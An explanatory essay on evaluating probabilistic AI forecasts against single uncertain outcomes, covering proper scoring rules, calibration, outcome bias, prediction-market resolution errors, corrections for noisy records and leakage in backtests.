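# Scoring AI judgments when the only answer key is one uncertain outcome

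## What a single outcome can and cannot show

AI systems now give judgments on many matters that nobody can check at the time, such as who will win an election, what a house will sell for, how long a patient will live or how a court will rule. To score such a judgment, an evaluator waits for the result and measures how closely the judgment matched it. Weather forecasters have worked this way for decades. But each result happens only once, and it could have been different.

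If a system gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, the result doesn't show how often she would win if the election were rerun. A valuation tool may price a house at $400,000, and the house may sell for $440,000 because two families happened to bid against each other that weekend. A hospital's model may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving a year, and the patient may die in the tenth month. A legal tool may give an appeal a 70% chance of success before it goes to three judges chosen by lottery.

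The *report*, p, is the number the system states. The *outcome* is what happened, one draw from what could have happened. The *true probability*, q, is the chance of that outcome given a stated body of information. (For the house, p is a price or a range, and a spread of possible prices replaces q.) Evaluators see p and the outcome, but not q.

### Two forecasters, one event

Suppose an event has q = 0.7. One forecaster says 0.7, and another with the same information says 0.95. A third says 0.5, for comparison. A common way to score them is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

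| Report | Score if the event happens (70% chance) | Score if it does not (30% chance) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.95 beats one who says 0.7 by 0.0875 if it happens, but loses by 0.4125, nearly five times as much, if it doesn't. The expected score for saying 0.95 is worse even than for saying 0.5. A single outcome determines the score a forecaster receives, but calculating the expected score requires q, the event's probability, because it averages the scores for both possible outcomes, weighted by their chances.

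A different scoring formula would not help. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's real belief gives the best expected score, but not necessarily the best score on a single outcome. Once a yes-or-no event has happened, every proper rule scores a higher reported probability at least as well as a lower one.

Counting right and wrong calls is even cruder. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares a similar pair of forecasters, Alice and Bob, on an event with a true probability of 0.6. Alice says 0.6 and Bob says 1. Both would bet on the event, so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, although Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

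A single outcome gives some information about q. Suppose q must be either 0.7 or 0.95, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. If the event happens, the observer should now be about 58% confident that q is 0.95, and if it doesn't, about 86% confident that q is 0.7. So when q is 0.7, the more common result is weak evidence for the wrong value. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 1 and the opposite happened.

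### What a probability means for something that happens once

All this assumes that a one-off event has a probability. In May 2011, days after American troops killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama told an interviewer that the intelligence had still left "a 55/45 situation" as to whether bin Laden was in the compound they raided. He was there, so Obama's 0.55 gets a Brier score of about 0.20, while an adviser who had declared his presence certain would have got a perfect zero. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) asks whether the outcome justified Obama's number in any sense, and how Obama himself understood it.

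On the frequency view, a probability is the share of times that something happens over a very long run of trials under identical conditions. This definition suits coins but fits the hospital's patient less well. Dawid's example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. An insurer can use the death rate among men of Sam's age who smoke as he does, but adding his diet or exercise changes the group and therefore the rate. With enough detail, the group shrinks to Sam alone. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and good data does not remove it. For example, a student's risk of failing a statistics exam could be estimated from that student's record in other exams or from everyone else's record in statistics. Both choices are sensible, but they usually give different answers.

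Another tradition treats probability as degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic analysis in terms of bets. Believing a claim to degree 0.7 means regarding 70 cents as the fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true (strictly, the units are utility, not money). This definition works for one-off events. But the orthodox version requires only that beliefs obey the probability calculus and change properly with new evidence, so 0.7 and 0.95 can both be acceptable degrees of belief in the same claim. Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of this view, suggested using frequencies to tie belief to the world. He argued that if someone habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

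(A further view, associated with Karl Popper, makes probability a physical tendency of the set-up. Dawid's complaint is that it gives little guidance on how to find the value except by looking at frequencies.)

Dawid's more constructive proposal starts instead with individual forecasts and tests them on groups. A forecaster gives a probability for each event, using a fixed body of information. The forecasts are then tested on every subset of events that this information can pick out, such as all Tuesdays that followed two wet days. In each subset, the average forecast should match the share of events that happened. Dawid shows that any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass all these tests must converge in the long run. This nearly defines the right answer, but the agreement holds only in the limit. The forecasts for any finite number of people could be changed and still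 pass, so the tests never determine a particular person's risk. There is also no method that guarantees forecasts that will pass. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes the related point that two machine-learned models can fit the data equally well on a large collection of reference classes and still disagree widely about individuals.

Dawid therefore argues that nobody should score a forecaster on closeness to an individual's "objective" risk, because "there are no such things!" Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends this argument to roulette. On this account, the usual odds are not a property of the wheel, since in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better than those odds do. Like every probability, the odds are the output of a method that keeps part of the available information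 and discards the rest. Höltgen also asks whether 0.6 is a better prediction than 0.4 if the event occurs. In hindsight it is, and a scoring rule can quantify the difference, but comparing individual predictions in this way does not validate the method that produced them.

From here on, q still means only the chance of the outcome given a stated body of information. One can picture it as the share of cases, among those that look alike on that information, in which the event would happen. The arithmetic above does not require q to be a hidden fact about Sam or about the appeal. Someone who merely believes 0.7 should also be 70% confident that the bolder forecaster will score better. However, Dawid's and Höltgen's arguments rule out scoring a system on its distance from q in a real case. Evaluators can do that only where they set the chances themselves, as in a simulation or with a shuffled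 deck.

A forecaster who says 0.95 where others say 0.7 may be overconfident, or may have seen a private poll. Dawid's argument implies that better-informed probabilities average out to the less-informed ones. So among many elections where public information supports a probability of 0.7, someone with good private polls might say 0.95 in two-thirds of them and 0.2 in the rest, which averages 0.7. Someone who says 0.95 in all of them has no such knowledge, but the two forecasters can give the same probability for any single election.

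### Judging decisions by how they turned out

People let outcomes sway their judgment of decisions even without a scoring formula. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates fifteen short accounts of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one account, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation should relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good.

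Every student saw both versions of each case, spaced apart, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, though they had shown the bias themselves.

The students might have suspected the physician of knowing more than the account said, so Baron and Hershey ran a version with money in which a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome. A man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

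In another of their experiments, the outcome made students more willing to rely on the classmate who had made the worse decision. They read about a classmate who drew a card from a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck for the second draw. A red card won. Switching makes sense after a loss, because a black card is evidence against the unknown deck, but makes less sense after a win. Among the 29 students who read that both draws lost, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose for them and 3 became more willing. Among the 29 who read that both draws won, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

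Twenty students is a small sample, but the main finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. Unlike in the original study, most participants thought that the outcome *should* count, so they would presumably not have called their ratings biased. Only 44 said that it should not count, and they still rated the decision higher after success, at 1.71 against 0.96.

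Baron and Hershey grant that a bad result is a fair clue to a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. An evaluator who cannot inspect the data behind a house valuation, for example, has some reason to read a large miss as a sign of bad data. The inference fails when the evaluator already has all the relevant information, as the participants in Baron and Hershey's experiments did.

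### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

With many outcomes, an evaluator can look for patterns in a forecaster's judgments. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *Overconfidence* means stating probabilities nearer to 0 or 1 than the evidence supports or, for a quantity such as a house price, giving ranges that are too narrow. A tool whose "90%" ranges contain the sale price only 60% of the time is overconfident.

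Imagine twenty events in two groups of ten. Seven happen in group A and three in group B.

| Forecaster | Reports for group A | Reports for group B | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always even | 0.5 | 0.5 | Good | None |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | Good | Some |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.05 | Poor | Same as moderate |
| Clairvoyant | 1 for the seven, 0 for the three | 1 for the three, 0 for the seven | Perfect | Perfect |

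The top and bottom rows are based on two weather forecasters in Dawid's paper. One always says 50% in a place where it rains half the time, and the other has a crystal ball. Both are well calibrated, so calibration alone cannot be the goal. The forecasts in the two middle rows rank the events in the same order and differ only in how extreme the probabilities are.

Whether a forecaster is calibrated depends on how we group the events. Höltgen calls forecasts calibrated over any chosen set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen. The overconfident forecaster passes this test over all twenty events, because the forecasts add up to 10 and ten events happened. The overconfidence shows only when we check the 0.95s and the 0.05s separately. From here on, calibration means this stricter kind, checked among events that received about the same forecast.

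Real data also show that a forecaster can be better calibrated than another and still score worse. Yang and colleagues tested language models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved before 11 October 2025. Llama-4-Scout had a slightly smaller average calibration error than the market's own prices (0.060 against 0.069) but a clearly worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187).

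These measures do not work for a single event. Discrimination needs at least one event that happened and one that did not. Höltgen notes that a lone prediction can be calibrated only if it is close to 0 or 1. If the event in the running example happens, the gap between the report and the outcome is 0.05 for the forecaster who said 0.95 and 0.30 for the one who said 0.7, so a calibration check on that case alone would favour the wrong forecaster.

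## Defining the question and recording the outcome

In practice, people argue about what the event was and whether it happened, though the examples so far assumed agreement on both. In 2025, a question about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July drew more than $200 million of trading on Polymarket, an online market where people bet on events. He then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or a matching set. The market settled on No. A forecaster who had foreseen the exact outfit, considered it a suit and given Yes a probability of 0.95 would have received a Brier score of 0.9025.

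### Writing a question that can be settled

Before anyone forecasts, the evaluator needs to specify the event, the deadline, the source that will be used to decide the answer, the cutoff for information forecasters may use, and a procedure for disputed or void results. Deciding and recording the answer is called *resolution*.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system in which AI agents write and resolve forecasting questions. Their instructions to the agents give "Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026?" as a question that needs work, because it doesn't define a meeting. A video call might count, or a handshake in a corridor. Here is one way to rewrite it:

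| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky speak to each other while physically in the same room. Phone and video calls do not count. |
| Dates | From 00:00 UTC on 15 October 2025 to 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2025. |
| Deciding source | Yes if at least two of Reuters, AP and AFP report such a meeting by 7 January 2026. Otherwise No. |
| Information cut-off | Forecasters submit by 12:00 UTC on 14 October 2025 and cannot revise. |
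| Disputes | Three judges who have not seen the forecasts vote. They void the question if the agencies' reports contradict each other and the judges cannot tell which is right. |

Some events are hard to define. For a war between China and Taiwan, Bosse and colleagues suggest asking whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, since "missile" is much easier to define than "war". The drawback is that a blockade without missiles would count as No. They also warn against relying on sources that may never exist. A question about whether AI investment will pass $150 billion "according to a report by Gartner, McKinsey or similar" fails if nobody publishes that figure in time.

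A question's deadline can change the answer. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, looked at Polymarket's prices one week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. Traders put the chance of a strike by 28 February at 0.20, by 31 March at 0.63 and by the end of the year at 0.75. The first price gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the last gets 0.0625, though traders set both prices on the same day.

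The information cut-off has to come before the event becomes public, and that usually happens some time before the platform resolves the question. During that gap, an AI system with web search may find the outcome in the news instead of forecasting it. Fan and colleagues therefore dated events by the first web report that met the market's own rule. Bosse and colleagues instead fixed the information by saving the research their agents gathered on 1,499 questions between 21 and 27 October 2025. They later gave GPT-5's saved research to Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been released in October.

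### How often the record is wrong

On Polymarket, someone proposes a result and puts up money as a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, the result stands. If someone does, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the result. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that users dispute about 1.5% of proposals in UMA's system. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 on Polymarket in October 2025, or 0.4%, but their total includes events that were still open.

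Neither figure is an error rate, because some disputes have no merit and wrong results can go unchallenged. Better wording may not prevent many disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports and late confirmation. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the models may just have been bad at spotting loose wording.

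To measure errors, someone has to resolve the questions again. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to do this for 100 of their questions, chosen at random. The AI resolver had given wrong yes-or-no answers to two questions and had failed to void two others. From these four mistakes, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert voided three questions, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has historically voided about 8%.

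Kota got much worse results from AI resolvers on 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The best single model agreed with Kalshi's own decision 82.4% of the time, and a vote among three models reached 83.4%. Letting the models debate lowered agreement to about 76%, because some models dropped right answers in favor of wrong ones that others gave confidently. Kota used small or older models that worked from a fixed packet of at most ten web sources. Bosse and colleagues used stronger agents that could keep searching, and their questions were selected for being easy to resolve. Kota's three models all agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. Kota suggests sending the rest to people.

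Errors may also be biased in one direction. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The AI agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. An agent with this habit will miss events that got little coverage far more often than it will report events that didn't happen.

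### What wrong records do to a score

Noise in a forecast's score comes from luck in the outcome and from errors in recording it. Luck averages out over enough questions, but recording errors don't, because they change which forecast scores best.

Suppose a resolver flips a fraction e of all results, at random. A recorded Yes is either a real Yes that survived or a real No that flipped, so its probability is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, which simplifies to q(1 − 2e) + e. A proper scoring rule rewards the best forecast of whatever the evaluator feeds into it, so this becomes the best report. With e = 5%:

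| True probability | Best-scoring report |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% |

Random flips therefore penalise confident forecasts, even when the confidence is justified. In the running example, the forecaster who says 0.95 when q is 0.7 now trails the honest forecaster by 0.0725 in expected Brier score, up slightly from 0.0625. But a forecaster who correctly says 2% now also has a worse expected score than one who says 6.8%. If the errors are instead one-sided, so that the resolver misses 10% of real events but never records one that didn't happen, the best report is 85.5% for a true probability of 95% and 1.8% for a true probability of 2%.

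The damage is larger under the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a perfect forecaster reports each one. If the resolver flips 5% of results, that forecaster would score better by never going below 9.1% or above 90.9%. The average gain is small, about 0.005 on an average loss of 0.55, but a single wrong record can reduce a score much more. A forecaster who said 99.9% for an event that happened loses 6.9 points if the resolver records No, while one who said 95% loses 3.0.

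Wrong records can also distort comparisons over time. Ferro (2017) points out in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that changes in the quality of the record can hide real changes in a forecaster's performance. An AI forecaster could improve from one year to the next without its score improving, because its evaluator had switched to a cheaper, less accurate resolver.

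### Correcting for known errors

If the evaluator knows how often the record is wrong, the score can be adjusted to match, on average, what a perfect record would have given. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for yes-or-no events. Let e₁ be the share of real events that the resolver records as No, and e₀ the share of non-events that it records as Yes. For a recorded Yes, the corrected score is

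[(1 − e₀) × (score if Yes) − e₁ × (score if No)] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁).

For a recorded No, the evaluator swaps the two scores and the two error rates. With q = 0.7 and both error rates at 5%, the corrected Brier scores are:

| Report | Recorded Yes (68% chance) | Recorded No (32% chance) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0678 | 0.5122 | 0.2100 |
| 0.95 | −0.0475 | 0.9525 | 0.2725 |

The correction makes the expected scores equal to those a perfect record would give, but it also makes luck on any one question count for more. On a single recorded Yes, the overconfident forecaster now wins by 0.115, up from 0.0875.

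Liu and Chen show that the variance of the corrected scores grows as the error rates rise. For the event above, error rates of 5% make the variance 28% higher than it would be with a perfect record, so an evaluator needs 28% more questions to get an equally precise average. With error rates of 20%, the evaluator needs about three times as many questions as with a perfect record.

The formula assumes that the error rates are known, that they are the same for every question, and that the resolver's mistakes are independent of the forecast, given the true outcome. The last assumption is doubtful when one language model resolves another's forecasts. The errors of Kota's three resolvers had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, and a forecaster built on a similar model might well share those errors.

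Correcting for the wrong error rate can also do harm. Bosse and colleagues' interval for the rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. Suppose a resolver flips 1.6% of results but the evaluator corrects for 9.8%. The best report for an event with a true probability of 95% is then 100%, so overestimating the errors rewards overconfidence.

Liu and Chen also propose a way to estimate the error rates without any checked answers, using how often pairs and trios of forecasters agree. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using this method for forecasts about whether scientific findings would replicate. The method requires forecasters whose mistakes are independent, which is hard to arrange with language models trained on much the same text.

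Ferro had already developed corrected scores for weather forecasts, including forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing. Naveau and Bessac (2018) explain the correction for measured quantities such as temperature in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*. Random instrument error increases the squared difference between forecast and measurement by the variance of that error, on average, so the evaluator subtracts that variance. They also propose averaging the score over the possible true outcomes given the record. These scores vary less, but the evaluator has to supply a probability distribution for the truth. For an election, this is the same probability that the forecaster was asked for.

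Evaluators have begun to use these corrections on AI weather models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses two records of past weather that disagree. It scores forecasts against each record while treating the other as the truth, and uses the disagreement between them as its error estimate.

### When the forecaster already knows

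An accurate record of outcomes can't be used to test a forecaster who has already seen it. Suppose a system has seen the results and gives a probability of 0.95 to events that happened and 0.05 to events that didn't. Its Brier score is 0.0025 every time, while a forecaster who hasn't seen the results and correctly gives 0.7 to events with a 70% chance of happening averages 0.21. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the system had seen the results or was good at forecasting.

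Paleka and colleagues collected cases of leakage in backtests, which are tests on past events. Some leakage comes from the choice of questions. In 2021, someone might reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher backtesting a model in 2025 might pick this question because the answer is known. But the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is 2025 can work out that the answer must be No. Likewise, if "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" has an answer by January 2024, the answer must be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

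Even 3.8% of questions can matter. If a model gets a perfect score on those questions instead of a typical 0.2, its average Brier score improves by 0.0076, which is more than the 0.006 gap between GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini in Bosse and colleagues' test.

Questions written from news articles have a similar problem, because newspapers report what happened. One dataset includes the question "Will a body be found inside a trash can" on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions, with no access to news. It chose the correct answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

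Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are restricted by date. The researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One page was dated January but mentioned the prize. Other leaks are harder to filter out. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, probably because today's search engine ranks results using information about what became important later.

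A model's stated training cut-off is also unreliable. One version of GPT-4o gave its cut-off as October 2023 and reported no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They admit that this might have been a good guess, since people were already discussing a November visit in October. They also have no proof that leakage inflated any published result, but they argue that nobody can rule it out.

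### Testing on past or future events

Backtesting gives results immediately and can use thousands of questions, which is also why researchers use resolved news events as training data. To limit leakage, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. They also suggest treating a model's release date, not its stated cut-off, as the limit of its knowledge. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a fixed news archive instead of live search, and their models could read only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. This reduces the risk of leakage but makes the test harder than real forecasting, where forecasters can read the latest news.

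Waiting for future events removes most of these problems because the answers don't exist yet, but it is slow. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions around the start of October 2025 and resolved them in mid-January 2026, and even that schedule limited the questions to events less than three months away. A model may have been replaced by the time its scores arrive. Waiting also doesn't stop a model from looking up a market price and repeating it.

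Even live tests can have the Queen Elizabeth problem if the organisers score them too early. Imagine 100 events, each with a 70% chance of happening by 31 December, of which 35 have happened by mid-November. Only those 35 questions have answers so far, and every answer is Yes. On these, a forecaster who always says 0.95 has an average Brier score of 0.0025, and one who always says 0.7 averages 0.09. If 70 of the events have happened by the deadline, the averages over all 100 are 0.2725 and 0.21, so the forecaster who says 0.7 now has the better score.

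## Choosing a score for yes-or-no predictions

An evaluator needs a formula that turns the reported probability and the outcome into a score. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and proposed the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, now called the Brier score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with first clearly stating, in 1956, the general condition such a formula must meet.

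### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster reports p. The expected score is q times the score for a Yes plus (1 − q) times the score for a No. A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever q is, no report has a better expected score than p = q. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report scores no better than any other.

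For the Brier score, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Multiplying out leaves q − 2pq + p². Adding and subtracting q² then gives

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which depends only on the event. The other term is the squared distance between the report and the true probability, and it is zero only when p = q. In the running example, q is 0.7, so the first term is 0.21 for any report. Reporting 0.95 adds 0.25², or 0.0625, for a total of 0.2725.

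*Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, notes that an agent can raise its trading profit by betting more on near-certain events, without forecasting any better. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer the Brier score to trading profit.

Log loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Its expected value is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

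The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p − q) ÷ [p(1 − p)]. It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the lowest point is at p = q. For q = 0.7, the minimum is 0.611, which is called the *entropy* of the event and corresponds to the 0.21 above. A forecaster who says 0.95 has an expected log loss of 0.935, which is 0.324 above the minimum. This excess is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

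The spherical score is less common. It is p ÷ √(p² + (1 − p)²) if the event happens and (1 − p) ÷ √(p² + (1 − p)²) if it doesn't. Higher scores are better. An arrow from the origin to the point (p, 1 − p) represents the report, and an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q) represents the true probabilities. The expected score is the length of the second arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two. It is greatest when both arrows point the same way, which happens only at p = q, so the score is proper.

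### Measures that miss or reward overconfidence

Here are the expected values of five measures for an event with q = 0.7, with reports of 0.5 and 1 included for comparison.

| Measure | Says 0.5 | Says 0.7 | Says 0.95 | Says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.2725 | 0.30 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.935 | infinite |
| Spherical score (higher is better) | 0.707 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 0.700 |
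| Accuracy (higher is better) | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Absolute error (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Accuracy is the share of events for which the forecaster favoured the right side, with a report of 0.5 counting as half right. It is proper, because no report has a higher expected score than an honest one. It is not strictly proper, because when the forecaster believes an event is more likely than not, every report above 0.5 has the same expected score. Accuracy therefore can't detect overconfidence that keeps the report on the same side of 0.5, however many questions are scored.

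Absolute error, the unsquared distance between the report and the outcome, is worse because it favours the overconfident forecaster on average, not just through luck. If the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which simplifies to q + p(1 − 2q). For q = 0.7 that is 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1. The best report is therefore 100% whenever an event is more likely than not, and 0% whenever it is less likely than not. Scoring more questions makes the overconfident forecaster's lead more certain.

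The *linear score*, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has the same fault because for a yes-or-no event it equals 1 minus the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, mention its "intuitive appeal" and show that it is improper for measured quantities too.

All three strictly proper scores in the table rank 0.7 first and 1 last, but they rank 0.5 and 0.95 differently. A forecast of 0.95 does worse than 0.5 by the Brier score and log loss, and slightly better by the spherical score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this kind of difference can persist even with infinite data. Every strictly proper score ranks a perfect forecaster first in the long run, but real forecasters are all imperfect, and which of them ranks highest can depend on the score.

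### How a score weights different decisions

The disagreements make more sense if we consider how people use a probability. Suppose a frost tonight would destroy a farmer's uncovered crop, and covering it costs c dollars for every dollar of crop. Covering is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above c.

Suppose the true chance is 0.7 but the farmer hears 0.95. If covering the field costs 50 cents per dollar of crop, the farmer covers it, as they would after an honest forecast. If it costs 97 cents, the farmer leaves the field uncovered on either forecast. But if it costs 80 cents, the farmer pays 80 cents to avoid an expected loss of 70 cents, and wastes 10 cents. The exaggeration does harm only when c, the cost per dollar of crop, is between 0.7 and 0.95, and the harm is then c − 0.7.

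The average harm over all values of c from 0 to 1 is 0.03125. Twice that is 0.0625, exactly the excess in the overconfident forecaster's Brier score. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves more generally that if users act on a model's stated probabilities and every cost ratio is equally likely, their expected loss (suitably scaled) is the model's Brier score.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a sum of this kind. The scores differ in the weight w(c) they give each threshold c. If a forecaster says p when the true probability is a lower q, the excess is the integral of (c − q)w(c) from q to p. A score is strictly proper if no stretch of thresholds has zero weight. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights for the Brier and log scores, and the weights for the other scores follow from the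 same theory.

| Rule | Weight at threshold c | Thresholds that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | All equally |
| Log | 1 ÷ [c(1 − c)] | Near 0 and 1 |
| Spherical | 1 ÷ [c² + (1 − c)²]^1.5 | Around 0.5 |
| Beta(2,8) | 72c(1 − c)⁷ | Low, with a peak at 0.125 |
| Beta(8,8) | Proportional to c⁷(1 − c)⁷ | Close to 0.5 |
| Accuracy | All of it at 0.5 | Only 0.5 |

The table explains the odd result for the spherical score. When the true probability is 0.7, predicting 0.5 causes bad decisions at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, where the spherical weight is high, while predicting 0.95 causes bad decisions at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.95, where the weight is lower.

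The two beta rules belong to a family in which the weight on each threshold c is proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives a proof that any positive α and β make the rule strictly proper. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, up to scale, and letting both fall to 0 gives the log score. If α is smaller than β, low thresholds count more. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, interpret α ÷ (α + β) as the loss from a false alarm, on a scale where the losses from a false alarm and a miss add up to 1. Raising α and β in proportion concentrates the weight around the threshold α ÷ (α + β).

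A lopsided weight can leave overconfidence at one end of the scale almost unpenalized. Under Beta(2,8), forecasting 0.95 when the true probability is 0.7 adds only 0.000015 to the expected loss. The mirror-image mistake, forecasting 0.05 when the true probability is 0.3, adds 0.099, more than 6,000 times as much. Beta(2,8) is still strictly proper. It would suit a hospital that wants to catch a rare complication and treats anyone with a risk above 10 or 15%, but it would be a poor way to test whether a legal tool's 95% forecasts deserve trust.

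An evaluator who knows what the forecasts are for could choose weights to fit that use. But experts can rarely name an exact cost ratio, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that asking them for a beta distribution makes the task harder, because they must also specify its spread. The paper recommends asking for a plausible range of thresholds and scoring over that range. This is easier to explain, but putting zero weight outside the range means the score is no longer strictly proper. With a range of 0.1 to 0.4, for example, reports of 0.7 and 0.95 would get the same score.

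### Brier or log?

Most evaluators choose between the Brier score and log loss, which differ most for predictions near 0 and 1. If an event doesn't happen, a prediction of 0.999 instead of 0.95 raises the Brier score only from 0.9025 to 0.998 but more than doubles the log loss. The Brier score can't exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit.

The Brier score and log loss can rank forecasters differently when an event is rare. Suppose a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing this year. One forecaster calls failure impossible, and another says the chance is 1 in 100. Compared with a forecast of 1 in 1,000, "impossible" adds 0.000001 to the expected Brier score and "1 in 100" adds 0.000081, so the forecaster who ruled out the disaster gets the better expected score. Under log loss, "1 in 100" adds 0.0067 to the expected score, while "impossible" makes it infinite.

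Inspecting a dam costs a tiny fraction of what a flood would, so nearly all the decisions that matter have thresholds close to zero. The log score puts most of its weight on those thresholds. The Brier ranking would be right if every cost ratio were equally likely instead.

*The problem with the Brier score* goes further, arguing that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score altogether. Its main argument is a simple example in which the Brier score favors the forecast that the authors intuitively consider worse. This is weak support for such a general conclusion, because the example above shows that which forecast is better can depend on the decision.

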